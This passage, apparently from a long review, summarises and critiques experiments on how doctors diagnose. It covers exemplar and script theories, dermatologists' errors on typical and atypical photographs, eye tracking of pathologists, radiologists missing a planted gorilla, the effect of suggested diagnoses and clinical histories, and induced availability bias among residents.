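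This is good evidence that people store irrelevant details about a patient and that those details can affect a diagnosis. An illness script for schizophrenia does not include details such as the patient being an accountant or having a sick wife. However, the participants were not doctors, and their only training in each disorder was a list of symptoms and a few written cases.

### Familiar words for a symptom

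A familiar detail can also be medically relevant. *Influence of Familiar Features on Diagnosis* (Dore, Brooks and colleagues, 2012) examines whether experience affects how people use individual findings as well as whole cases. Young summarises earlier work by Dore and others in which beginners gave more weight to a symptom if they had seen that description of it before.

Young's own experiments described symptoms through examples. For "inflated self-esteem", one description was of a woman who expects to join the space programme although she hasn't finished high school. When a case supported two disorders equally, participants favoured the one whose symptoms appeared in familiar words. In the first of these experiments, this preference remained among participants who could consistently identify the symptoms in both familiar and unfamiliar descriptions, so it probably wasn't just a failure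 to recognise the unfamiliar ones as symptoms.

In a later experiment, Young asked participants to enter at least three symptoms in separate boxes before giving a diagnosis. More of them then said they had diagnosed by counting symptoms, but they still favoured the familiar descriptions. Allen, Brooks and colleagues found in *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance* (1988) that in skin disease too, the examples people saw while learning diagnostic rules substantially biased their accuracy.

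These results fit the idea that people use both general knowledge and remembered cases to interpret a single finding. They are weaker evidence for exemplar theory than those of Allen and Albert, because a script could also store common ways of describing a symptom.

### Telling people how to think

If doctors can use either similarity or analysis, instructions might change how much they rely on each. *Coordination of Analytic and Similarity-Based Processing Strategies and Expertise in Dermatological Diagnosis* (Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman, 2001) tested 12 medical students who had not begun clinical training. The test cases were typical or atypical of their disease, and similar or dissimilar to cases from the training phase. Better results on typical cases would indicate that the students were analyzing features, and better results on similar cases would indicate that they were using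 earlier examples.

According to Norman, similarity to an earlier photograph raised the students' accuracy by 28 to 44 percent. The students also did better when they used a strategy based on similarity, especially on atypical cases. An atypical rash has few of the features on a student's list, so a similar photograph seen earlier may be the best clue.

Kulatunga-Moruzi and colleagues contrast this with residents, who had improved by adopting an analytic strategy. Residents may already notice resemblances without being told to, and so gain more from checking them. But the experiment tested only students, and 12 are too few for a firm comparison with people in other studies.

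Brooks and colleagues found that doctors benefited equally from similarity however they approached a case. This seems to conflict with the idea that instructions can change how much people rely on similarity, but both can be true if instructions change overall accuracy while the earlier case still influences the diagnosis. Eva describes an experiment in which complete beginners read ECGs. Those told both to trust a feeling of similarity and to consider the features explicitly did better than those told to do only one of these, and the two single-instruction groups did equally well.

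### The errors that dermatologists make

The cases that experts get wrong provide another kind of evidence. If expertise consists of mastering rules about features, doctors should master typical cases first, because those have most of the features in the rules. Experts should then make most of their remaining errors on atypical cases.

In the first part of their 1988 study, Norman and colleagues tested this with 100 photographs of 20 common skin disorders. A dermatologist had judged two photographs of each disorder typical and three atypical. Six first-year residents in family medicine, six general practitioners and six dermatologists diagnosed each photograph as quickly as they could.

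The shares of errors in the table are adjusted for the smaller number of typical photographs, so a share of 50 percent would mean that people were equally likely to misdiagnose typical and atypical photographs. The last two columns are approximate error rates calculated from the first two.

| Group | All errors | Typical photographs' share of errors | Error rate, typical | Error rate, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
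| Residents | 44% | 40% | 34% | 51% |
| General practitioners | 33% | 42% | 27% | 37% |
| Dermatologists | 14.5% | 40% | 11% | 17% |

The dermatologists made a third as many errors as the residents, but the important result is that typical photographs accounted for the same share of errors in both groups. Norman and Brooks later put this share at about 40 percent. Without the allowance for numbers, it would be roughly 31 percent for both groups.

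One dermatologist had classified the photographs as typical or atypical, so Norman and colleagues also asked general practitioners to rate 69 of them. The raters mostly agreed about the typical photographs but called many of the "atypical" ones typical. Among the photographs on which all the raters agreed, typical ones accounted for 34 or 35 percent of the errors in every group.

Carelessness does not explain the pattern well. Dermatologists took 7.7 seconds on average when they were right and 17.5 seconds when they were wrong. They also had the most trouble with the same photographs as residents did, whereas random errors would have been spread evenly across easy and hard photographs.

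*The Development of Expertise in Dermatology* (Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1989), a longer report, covers five levels of training, from second-year students to dermatologists. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 87 percent across the groups. The report has the same number of photographs and of people per group as the 1988 study, and the two probably share much of their data. It concludes that experts recognise patterns quickly and err by confusing a patient with similar earlier ones. A doctor can make this error with a typical case, if they remember a patient with another disease who looked much the same. This explanation would also fit Norman and Brooks's finding that dermatologists were poor at predicting their colleagues' errors.

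The results are stronger evidence against rules than for exemplars. Norman and colleagues acknowledged in 1988 that their result was also a problem for a simple exemplar theory. Under that theory, typical cases should become especially easy for experts, who have seen many more typical patients than atypical ones. To explain why they didn't, the researchers suggested that the patients a doctor can recall change from moment to moment, depending on the setting and the preceding cases. This explanation is reasonable, but they added it after seeing the results. With six people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest change in the share of errors.

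### A planted case that made no difference

In *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino, Norman and colleagues (2020) tested whether having seen a similar case affects diagnosis in emergency medicine. Medical students who had not begun clinical training, residents, and experienced emergency physicians first read cases with a diagnosis attached and judged whether it was right. They then diagnosed new written cases.

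Each new case fitted two diseases equally well, such as pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, with five findings supporting each. Ten emergency physicians not otherwise involved had checked that the cases were balanced. An earlier case pointed clearly to one of the two diseases, and its patient shared either all or none of seven personal characteristics with the new patient.

If similarity matters, people should choose disease A more often after a similar case of A than after a similar case of B. The table gives the combined results for all participants and the percentage of students' answers that named A or B.

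| Earlier case | Earlier patient's characteristics | All participants: chose A | Students: named A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | Similar | 36% | 84% |
| Disease B | Similar | 36% | 87% |
| Disease A | Different | 44% | 94% |
| None | | 47% | 73% |

People chose A equally often after either kind of similar patient. Only the students benefited. They were more likely to name one of the two plausible diseases if they had seen a case of either. Monteiro and colleagues attribute this to priming of a whole group of related diseases, so that reading about pneumonia would also bring pulmonary embolism to mind. The residents and experienced physicians named one of the two 98 percent of the time, with or without an earlier case.

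The paper contains several inconsistencies. The abstract gives 39 residents and 40 experienced physicians, but the methods section gives 34 and 35. The smaller numbers are probably right, because they fit the degrees of freedom in the analysis, which depend on the number of participants. The text refers to eight pairs of diseases, but the table lists only six. The analysis also treated the four conditions as if each had different participants, although every participant saw all four.

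A more serious problem is that the F statistics and p-values reported for the main test don't match, so at least one number in each pair must be wrong. For disease A, the paper gives an F statistic, which measures how far the conditions differed relative to chance variation, of 7.28 and a p-value of 0.28. With this much data, an F of 7.28 would give a p-value of about 0.0001. The figures for disease B, 4.87 and 0.19, are also inconsistent.

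If the F statistics are correct, the conditions differed by more than chance would explain. That difference wouldn't be evidence for exemplar theory, though, because people chose A no more often after a similar patient with A than after one with B. The percentages therefore support the paper's conclusion, although the reported statistics can't.

### Pictures, experience and numbers

Low statistical power, meaning too little data to detect a real effect, is only part of the explanation. Each participant diagnosed two cases of each kind, so each percentage for the whole group is based on about 200 answers. If those answers were independent, the margin of error on the comparison between the two kinds of similar patient would be about plus or minus nine points. The comparable difference in the experiment with Allen and Albert was almost 14 points, so Monteiro and colleagues would probably have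 detected an effect of that size in the whole group. But they could have missed a substantial effect among the 34 residents, for whom the margin is about 16 points.

Monteiro and colleagues worried that the experienced doctors' scores were too close to 100 percent to show any benefit. That concern applies to whether the doctors named either disease, but not to which one they named, because the cases were balanced between the two diseases and an earlier patient could have influenced the choice.

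The use of written cases is another possible explanation. Norman had warned in 2005 that the large effects with skin disorders might not extend beyond visual material. Two photographs of a rash can resemble each other in colour, texture and many other ways, but two written cases share only the details researchers give them. In *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (2006), Thibaut and Gelaes re-examined experiments in which Brooks and others had found that earlier examples influenced people who already had a perfect rule for classifying the items. The effect disappeared when Thibaut and Gelaes controlled for two possible flaws in the original design, and returned when the new items looked more like the old ones.

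The effect can still occur with text. Albert's case was presented only in writing, and the banker's age and job were written beside his tracing. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that reading an ECG or a skin lesion takes so much concentration that people can attend to only a few other details, so a match on those details has more influence. Their own carefully balanced cases may instead have encouraged doctors to weigh the findings.

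Researchers may also misjudge which cases seem similar to the person making the diagnosis. *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity* (2026) compares how alike skin lesions seemed to people without medical training before and after they learned to sort the lesions into ten categories. If training changes which cases look alike, seven matching personal characteristics might make two patients seem similar to a student but not to an emergency physician.

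Monteiro and colleagues favour experience as the explanation. A doctor with thousands of remembered patients should be less affected by one more, as the exemplar formula implies. Young's participants had seen only a handful of cases of each disorder, so each case made up a large part of their experience.

But experience explains the other results less easily. The general practitioners and residents in the skin experiments had patients of their own to remember, and still benefited from the planted cases. Hatala and colleagues found an effect in residents but none in students, the opposite of what Monteiro and colleagues found. Hatala's residents diagnosed fewer than half the tracings correctly even without a misleading example, so they were not experts at this task. That might explain why a single misleading example could sway them, but not why the less experienced students were unaffected.

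Exemplar theory is compatible with either result, so the null result doesn't refute the theory, but the null result limits how far the skin and ECG findings apply to experienced doctors reading written cases. A better test would give the same doctors both photographs and written cases, ask them beforehand how similar the paired cases seem, and compare diseases they see every week with ones they have rarely seen.

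## Experiments on what doctors notice and how they interpret it

A written case lists the findings, but with a real patient, a rash or an x-ray, the doctor has to find them first. The breathless man's doctor may never look at his calves, may look without noticing that the left one is larger, or may notice the difference and attribute it to his heart. The doctor would miss the clot in all three cases, but a reminder to examine the legs would help only in the first. To separate these failures, researchers track people's eye movements, ask them to list the signs they can see, and change what they believe about a patient before they look.

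### Tracking the eyes

An eye tracker records where on a screen a person is looking, often hundreds of times a second. The eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade). Researchers mark the parts of the image that matter for the diagnosis and measure how soon and for how long a person looks at them.

In *Expertise in clinical pathology*, Jaarsma, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) recorded 13 pathologists, 12 residents and 13 second-year medical students as they diagnosed seven slides of colon tissue. The participants used a digital microscope, which let them zoom in and move around the slide.

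| Average per slide | Students | Residents | Pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 152 seconds | 110 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Sideways movements of the slide | 58 | 53 | 26 |
| Share of time at low magnification | 36% | 34% | 47% |
| Share of the slide viewed at medium magnification | 26% | 10% | 6% |
| Share of viewing time before reaching a relevant area | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Length of a fixation | 284 ms | 245 ms | 257 ms |
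| Length of a saccade | 157 pixels | 151 pixels | 153 pixels |

The pathologists moved the slide about half as often as the others and spent more time looking at the tissue from a distance. In their explanations, students used an unusually high number of words for colours and shapes, such as "purple" and "round", while pathologists favoured judgements such as "normal" and "irregular". This fits the theory of encapsulation.

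Earlier studies, mostly with still images, had found that experts' eyes make longer jumps (saccades) and reach abnormalities sooner. In this study, the groups' fixations and saccades did not differ significantly, and the pathologists reached the relevant areas later than the students did. The pathologists may have surveyed the whole slide first. The measure may also have been misleading, because it counted a visit only above a certain magnification. A pathologist who recognised a tumour at a lower magnification would have been recorded as not having reached it yet.

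People can look at the abnormal part of an ECG and still make the wrong diagnosis. Edwards, Gallagher and MacInnes (2026), in *Prior knowledge of normal ECGs enhances accuracy in ECG interpretation*, tracked where 34 medical students looked while reading 30 ECGs. Students who gave a wrong answer had spent longer on the main abnormality than those who gave the right one. Some of this difference probably arose because wrong answers generally took longer. For two of the five heart conditions, the researchers also counted every part of the tracing as abnormal, so almost any look at the tracing counted as looking at an abnormality.

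In other tasks, looking longer can accompany a correct answer. Södervik, Hanski and colleagues (2023) had 34 pharmacy students read about a customer with a delayed allergic reaction to an antibiotic in *Clinical reasoning in pharmacy*. The 20 who solved the case spent longer on the first relevant sentences than those who didn't, although both groups took about the same time overall. People may therefore look longer at something because they recognise its importance or because they can't make sense of it, and researchers can't tell which from eye tracking alone.

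### What experts take in at a glance

Experts in medical images often form a useful impression before they have searched the image. Reingold and Sheridan, in a review cited by Jaarsma and colleagues, attribute this to a wide visual span. Experts take in a larger area around each fixation, so they can process much of an image at once.

*The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which senior radiologists saw a series of chest x-rays for half a second each, long enough for about two fixations. They later recognised 59 percent of the abnormal x-rays, and wrongly thought they had seen 25 percent of the new ones. They did about as well with photographs of faces. The test measured memory rather than diagnosis, but to remember an x-ray the radiologists must have taken in something distinctive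 about it.

A first impression can also direct the search that follows. In an earlier experiment, Jaarsma and colleagues showed people pictures of tissue for two seconds. During the last second, residents kept looking at one area, while pathologists' eyes moved around more. The researchers concluded that the residents were checking an abnormality they had already found, while the pathologists were looking for anything else.

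### Learning to see skin lesions

Novices can learn to see images differently within days. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, Jacoby and Kellman trained psychology students on ten kinds of skin lesion, including warts, moles and several cancers. On each of 500 trials, a student saw two lesions, chose the one that matched a given name, and then learned what both were. Their average accuracy on new pictures rose from 17 to 73 percent. These figures cover 31 of the 49 people recruited. The researchers excluded 15 for failing attention checks and three for improving too little, which slightly inflates the gain.

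Before and after the training, the students rated how alike pairs of lesions looked, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating for two lesions of the same kind rose from 5.57 to 6.23, and the average for two different kinds fell from 4.24 to 3.97. In the exemplar model, similarity should change in this way when attention weights shift towards the features that separate the categories.

Kinds with overlapping names, such as basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, came to look less alike by about as much as other pairs did (0.25 points compared with 0.27). This suggests that students weren't just remembering the names and rating two "carcinomas" as alike for that reason. Students also tended to be best at identifying the kinds whose members had come to look more alike. But the study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the change could have come from simply seeing hundreds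 of lesions.

The change varied widely between diseases. Haemangiomas (harmless growths of blood vessels) came to look 2.21 points more alike, while basal cell carcinomas came to look slightly less alike. Haemangiomas also came to look more like nodular melanomas, a dangerous cancer, yet students identified these two better than any others. Evidently, students can learn to tell two diseases apart without the diseases coming to look less alike overall.

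Edwards and colleagues tested a much simpler kind of preparation. Before the ECG test, some students studied five normal tracings and knew they were normal. Others saw the same tracings without being told, and a third group saw chest x-rays. The students who knew the tracings were normal answered 61 percent of the test correctly, compared with 48 percent for those who didn't know and 56 percent for those who saw x-rays. The clearest difference was between the two groups that saw the same tracings. Compared with the x-rays, the unlabelled tracings may have lowered scores more than the labelled ones raised them, perhaps because students searched the unlabelled tracings for abnormalities that weren't there.

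### A gorilla in the lungs

Experts can also look directly at something and fail to see it. National Geographic describes an experiment in which the psychologist Trafton Drew asked 24 radiologists to check five patients' lung scans for cancer. The radiologists scrolled through hundreds of images, looking for small white blobs. Drew's team had added a cartoon gorilla to five consecutive images of the 239 in the last patient's scan.

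According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*, 20 of the 24 radiologists (83 percent) missed the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked right at it but failed to detect it. None of the untrained volunteers saw the gorilla, and they were also much worse than the radiologists at finding signs of cancer. Brigham Clinical & Research News (2022) reports that Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, and his co-authors call such lapses "normal blindness" because they don't mean that anything is wrong with a person's eyes.

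People miss the gorilla because they are looking for one kind of thing and so notice less of everything else. This trade-off may be worthwhile when they are looking for a tumour, and overlooking a cartoon gorilla does not harm patients. National Geographic also mentions a more realistic case, in which about 60 percent of radiologists failed to notice that a collarbone was missing from a chest x-ray.

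Finding one abnormality can have a similar effect. Norman and colleagues describe a study by Kevin Berbaum and others, who added an artificial lump to chest x-rays and found that radiologists then noticed fewer of the real abnormalities. Berbaum calls this "satisfaction of search". It is a particular danger for a patient with two diseases, like the breathless man.

### Obvious signs that doctors overlook

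Doctors also miss signs of the disease they are trying to diagnose. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000) showed medical students and experts head-and-shoulders photographs of patients, mostly taken from textbooks. Each photograph showed a key sign of the patient's disease. When the researchers also described the sign in words, both groups' diagnostic accuracy rose by about 20 percent.

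The participants therefore knew what the sign meant but had not used it. They may have missed it, or seen it without realising that it mattered. A description could help in either case, because it also shows which detail in a photograph is important.

Lists of findings are similarly ambiguous. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004), in *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis*, note that clinicians routinely report fewer features than they later agree are present. The clinicians presumably overlooked some of the unreported features and may have left out others as unimportant.

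### Suggesting a diagnosis first

In the experiment with photographs, people reported more of the key signs when they knew the correct diagnosis. LeBlanc, Norman and Brooks (2001), in *Effect of a Diagnostic Suggestion on Diagnostic Accuracy*, examined what happens when a suggested diagnosis is wrong. Medical students and residents saw photographs of patients with fairly well-known diseases, such as lupus. Before making a diagnosis, they judged how plausible a suggested disease was. The suggestion was either the correct disease or a believable alternative.

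Hannah and Brooks (2006), in *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli*, report that suggesting a disease changed the probability that people would accept it by 20 to 70 percent. The suggestion also made people more likely to list signs that fitted the suggested disease. It therefore helped them find real evidence when it was correct, but led them towards evidence for the wrong disease when it was not.

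LeBlanc (1996), in *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis*, had proposed a mechanism based on research into reading. People detect a letter more easily in a word than on its own or in a random string. In a model by McClelland and Rumelhart, the lines on the page activate letters in the reader's mind, and the letters activate words. An active word then strengthens its own letters, so the reader can recognise a smudged letter from less ink. If diseases and signs work in the same way, a doctor who is thinking of lupus needs less redness on the cheeks to see a lupus rash. That doctor would detect a real rash more easily, but would also be more likely to mistake an ordinary flush for one.

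This model implies that a stronger belief in a diagnosis should have a stronger effect. LeBlanc found instead that novices reported more of a disease's signs whenever they had it in mind, however strongly they believed the patient had it. LeBlanc thought having a diagnosis in mind simply directs attention to the relevant signs.

Later experiments also suggest that having a diagnosis in mind matters more than the number of alternatives. LeBlanc, Norman and colleagues gave students ECGs with a suggested diagnosis, telling them either that there were three possible diagnoses or that there were ten. The suggestion influenced the features they reported just as much with the short list, even though the alternatives were easier to consider.

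The doctoral thesis *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features* tested whether a second suggestion could undo the first. Suggesting a rival disease changed people's diagnoses a lot but changed the signs they reported very little. This makes it harder to correct a first impression by asking for alternatives. The breathless man's doctor might consider a clot, but then weigh it against a list of findings compiled with heart failure in mind.

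### A note attached to an X-ray

Norman and colleagues measured these effects in experts in a 1992 study. The study used chest x-rays of children, half of whom had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. Bronchiolitis can produce five features on an x-ray, including over-inflated lungs and thickened airway walls, but other diseases can also produce each of these.

First, three eminent children's radiologists marked which of the five features they saw on each of 50 x-rays, and did so again a week later. They had no information about the children and did not have to give a diagnosis. On 25 occasions, a radiologist changed four of the five answers for the same x-ray. On 20 of those occasions, all four changes went in the same direction, from present to absent or the reverse. This would have happened only about three times if the radiologists had judged each feature separately. They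 had apparently formed an overall opinion about whether the child was ill, and decided doubtful features to fit it.

In the next experiment, four experts read the x-rays with a short note attached. One version listed fever, cough and rapid breathing, and the other described a routine check of a healthy child before an operation. Clear-cut x-rays always came with a matching note, so that the experts would trust the notes. For the 26 ambiguous x-rays, two experts saw each version. Four first-year radiology residents then did the same task. The table shows how many of the five features they reported on the ambiguous x-rays.

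| Ambiguous x-rays | Experts: ill child | Experts: healthy child | Residents: ill child | Residents: healthy child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of children with bronchiolitis | 1.79 | 1.50 | 2.29 | 1.79 |
| 14 of children without it | 1.36 | 0.67 | 1.54 | 0.89 |

The note about an ill child raised the number of features the experts reported by 48 percent across all 26 x-rays. In the table, their count rose by 19 percent for children with bronchiolitis and doubled for children without it, where most reported features are false findings. Norman and Brooks later described the increase as about 50 percent on normal and abnormal films alike, which does not match the table.

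Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates two possible effects of the note. It could make radiologists readier to report features, whether or not they are there, or it could help them distinguish real features from imagined ones. The usual measure of the ability to distinguish them is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of real features a person reports, and F is the proportion of absent features the person reports. The function z converts each proportion to a position on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell real features from absent ones. If the note only makes people more willing to report features, H and F both rise and d′ stays the same.

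We can roughly estimate d′ by taking H as the average share of bronchiolitis x-rays on which the experts reported a given feature, and F as the same share for healthy children's x-rays. Norman and colleagues reported an H of 32 percent and an F of 28 percent with the note about an ill child, which gives a d′ of 0.12. With the other note, H was 34 percent and F was 14 percent, which gives a d′ of 0.67. By this estimate, the suggestion of illness made experts worse at distinguishing sick children from healthy ones.

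That conclusion is tentative. The counts in the table imply slightly different percentages, which narrow the gap to 0.24 and 0.58. Norman and colleagues found the note's uneven effect on the two kinds of x-ray statistically significant in one analysis but not in another, and saw no sign of it among the residents.

The experiment also had no condition without a note, so the doubling could mean either that suggesting illness created false findings or that suggesting health prevented them. Norman and colleagues thought their experts' results fitted the second explanation better, because radiologists had reported many features in healthy children even without a note. Those radiologists had good reason to expect bronchiolitis, since their form listed only signs of that disease and half the x-rays came from children who had it.

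### Changing what a finding means

A doctor who reads "left calf slightly larger than right" will notice the difference but can still misjudge what it means. In 2012, Olga Kostopoulou and others measured how far doctors interpret new information in favour of the diagnosis they already prefer. In *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (2014), Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer call this tendency a robust finding in human judgement generally.

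To measure such distortion, researchers need to know how doctors interpret a finding when they don't already favor a diagnosis. For example, doctors who know nothing else about the breathless man might say that a poor night's sleep is equally likely with heart failure and with a clot. If doctors who already suspect heart failure say that it points to heart failure, the difference between the two groups' ratings measures the distortion.

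Small distortions in how a doctor interprets findings can add up. A doctor might think heart failure and a clot are equally likely, then hear four findings that are neutral between them. If the doctor treats each one as 1.5 times more common in heart failure, the odds of heart failure rise to 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and the doctor's confidence in it rises from 50 to 84 percent. This would look like anchoring bias, although the doctor considered every finding.

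Nurek and colleagues distinguish two ways a doctor can overrate a finding as evidence for heart failure over a clot. The doctor may exaggerate how well the finding fits heart failure, or underestimate how well it fits a clot. Both errors have the same effect on the odds, but a doctor making the second would benefit more from being asked how a clot could explain the finding.

Doctors are sometimes right to interpret a finding in context. Norman and colleagues point out that a heart can look enlarged on an x-ray because the patient was turned slightly, so a radiologist should consider what else is known before calling it abnormal. The error is using the same information twice. If a doctor attributes the swollen calf to heart failure because of the man's record, and then counts the calf as further evidence of heart failure, the record has influenced the diagnosis both directly and through the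 calf.

### When a patient's history helps

Most histories are accurate, and radiologists usually benefit from them. Norman and colleagues review studies in which a history or tentative diagnosis helped radiologists detect more fractures and chest abnormalities, with few or no extra false alarms. One study found no benefit, and hints about the type of abnormality didn't help people find small lumps in the lungs. A hypothesis may be more useful for combining several vague signs than for spotting a single object. But in all these studies the history agreed with the final diagnosis, so it could hardly do harm.

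Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999), in *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation*, gave ten ECGs to 30 final-year medical students, 15 residents and 15 cardiologists. Each ECG came with a history that suggested the correct diagnosis, a history that suggested the most plausible alternative, or no history. A helpful history raised accuracy by 4 to 12 percent, depending on the level of training. A misleading one lowered it by 19 percent for students, 25 percent for residents and 5 percent for cardiologists. The histories also changed which ECG features participants at all three levels listed.

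We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how often a history must be correct to help on average. If a correct history raises accuracy by g and a misleading one lowers it by l, histories help overall when the share that are correct is greater than l / (g + l). For residents, l is 25 and g is between 4 and 12, so the threshold is between 68 and 86 percent. For cardiologists, it is only 29 to 56 percent. Each person read just ten tracings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but misleading histories clearly reduced the residents' accuracy more than the cardiologists'.

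More experienced doctors may gain more from a good case description. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, a short description improved accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations among residents, compared with 0.38 among senior students and 0.29 among junior students. It helped with abnormal wave shapes but made little difference to disturbed rhythms, which a reader can often recognise from the tracing alone.

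Reading the patient's history first can also save time. In *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents' Diagnostic Accuracy*, Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues (2022) gave 52 cardiology residents 12 ambiguous cases of chest pain, based on real patients. Those who read the history first spent 40 seconds on the ECG, compared with 64 seconds for those who saw the ECG first. The two groups were almost equally accurate, scoring 0.75 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

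The residents who began with the history had scored 0.73 before seeing the ECG, so the ECG added almost nothing to their accuracy. They could read it quickly without losing much accuracy because the history had usually led them to the right answer. The experiment did not include deliberately misleading histories. After such a history, a quick reading might miss the one finding that could correct the diagnosis.

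## Experiments that induce anchoring and availability errors

Researchers can study a bias directly by suggesting a wrong diagnosis to doctors and counting how often the doctors then give it. Experiments have suggested it through an earlier case, a misleading finding or a referral letter. Sílvia Mamede of Erasmus University in Rotterdam led many of these experiments, which used vignettes.

### A look-alike case beforehand

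Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 18 first-year and 18 second-year internal medicine residents. The residents first judged the diagnoses attached to six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which had similar findings to an earlier case but a different cause. For example, a resident who had just judged a case of inflammatory bowel disease would see other patients whose diarrhoea had a different cause. Finally, the residents reconsidered those four cases by going through the findings systematically.

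| Average score out of 4 | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Other cases, quick diagnosis | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Look-alike cases, quick diagnosis | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| Look-alike cases, reconsidered | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on the look-alike cases, as availability bias predicts. They gave the earlier diagnosis in an average of 1.44 of four cases when they had just seen it, compared with 0.72 when they had not. When they reconsidered the cases, they regained three quarters of the points they had lost (0.48 of 0.64).

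The first-year residents, by contrast, did better on the look-alike cases. Averaged over both years, the scores for look-alike and other cases were almost identical, at 1.79 and 1.81. The evidence for availability bias therefore comes entirely from the 18 second-year residents. The first-years' gain and the second-years' loss were both statistically significant, so it would be inconsistent to accept the loss and dismiss the gain as chance. Perhaps the earlier case reminded the first-years of a group of related diseases, as Monteiro and colleagues suggested for their students. But one year of training seems a small difference to explain opposite effects.

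In the third phase, the residents reconsidered only the look-alike cases, so the experiment can't show whether reflection corrects availability bias specifically or improves diagnosis in general. The first-years also improved, although the earlier cases hadn't made their diagnoses worse. Some of the gain may have come from reading the case twice.

Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) has a headline that goes well beyond the experiment, which compared first- and second-year trainees. The article also reports a useful objection from an editorial about the experiment. Steven Pauker and John Wong, who wrote the editorial, pointed out that doctors have to reflect selectively because reflection takes time, and that nobody had explained how to tell when a helpful shortcut has become a bias. The earlier diagnosis was wrong for every look-alike case, so the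 experiment measured the errors availability can cause but not its benefits. During an outbreak, for example, a doctor who has just seen one case of a disease has good reason to suspect another.

Doctors can show availability bias after reading about a disease, even if they haven't seen a case. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014) asked 38 residents to read the Wikipedia entry on either Q fever or Legionnaires' disease. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, the residents diagnosed eight cases. Two resembled the disease they had read about, and two resembled the other one.

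On a scale from 0 to 1, the residents scored 0.56 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other disease. They wrongly diagnosed a disease 0.61 times on average if they had read about it and 0.29 times if they hadn't. If those averages are out of two cases, reading about the disease added 0.16 errors per case, which is enough to explain the loss of accuracy. After systematic reflection, the residents scored 0.71 on the cases that had misled them.

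This result is clearer evidence of availability bias than the 2010 experiment, because the effect appeared in the participants as a whole. It is also harder to explain with a pure exemplar theory, because the residents had read a general description of a disease and so had no new patient to remember. Script theory can explain the result if reading about a disease makes its script easier to activate for several hours.

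### A larger attempt that failed

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, tried to induce availability bias in 117 residents at three hospitals in the Netherlands and the United States. Half the residents judged cases of pneumonia and of hypercapnia, which is excess carbon dioxide in the blood. The other half judged cases of Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymph system, and of ileus, in which the bowel stops moving its contents along. Everyone then diagnosed the same eight cases, four resembling the first pair of diseases and four the second, so each group served as a comparison for the other. The comparison is necessary because some doctors will mistake a case for pneumonia even if they haven't just read about it.

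The residents did not give a planted diagnosis significantly more often after seeing it. No more than 20 residents gave the planted diagnosis for any one case. Staal and colleagues suggest that their cases had too many possible causes, which may have prompted the residents to analyse them.

Time pressure or the residents' range of experience could also explain the result. Staal and colleagues describe no instruction to hurry, and their residents spent about two minutes on each case, whereas participants in Mamede's experiment had to diagnose quickly. Their residents also ranged from the first to the sixth year of training. If look-alike cases help beginners and harm more advanced trainees, the two effects could have cancelled each other out. A small sample is a less likely reason, since their experiment had more than three times as many participants as the one it was based on.

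Staal and colleagues had not induced the bias, so they examined how long all the diagnoses took. The residents were faster when they were right (115 seconds) than when they were wrong (129 seconds). This was true within individuals, so the difference wasn't just due to better diagnosticians working faster. Quick diagnoses are therefore not especially error-prone, though residents may have been quicker on easier cases.

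A few residents gave the planted diagnosis after seeing it. These errors took 115 seconds on average, the same as correct diagnoses, while other errors took 136. The difference between the two kinds of error could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if the residents had recognised a familiar pattern that happened to be the wrong one. Confidence was not much help in detecting mistakes, since residents' average confidence accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in their average accuracy. This makes it hard to follow the advice to slow down only when necessary.

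### A misleading finding at the start

The patient's own story can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Mamede's group studied "salient distracting features", which are striking findings strongly tied to one disease but irrelevant to the patient's actual problem. *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (Mamede, Splinter and colleagues, 2012) describes a patient with weak muscles who takes pravastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Such drugs can damage muscle, so a doctor may blame the pravastatin and miss the overactive thyroid that is causing the weakness. The words "heart failure" in the breathless man's record could distract his doctor in much the same way, although heart failure isn't wholly irrelevant to a clot.

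The 2012 paper reanalysed an earlier experiment with 34 residents and 50 medical students. Each participant diagnosed four cases quickly, knowing that a word puzzle would follow, and four by reflection. For the reflective cases, they wrote an initial diagnosis, listed the findings for and against it, did the same for alternative diagnoses, and then chose one. Five experienced internists later identified the distracting features in each case and the wrong diagnoses those features might suggest.

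| Residents' diagnoses | Quick | Reflective |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58 | 71 |
| Plausible but incorrect | 25 | 29 |
| Wrong, matching a distracting feature | 29 | 16 |
| Wrong for other reasons | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 136 | 136 |

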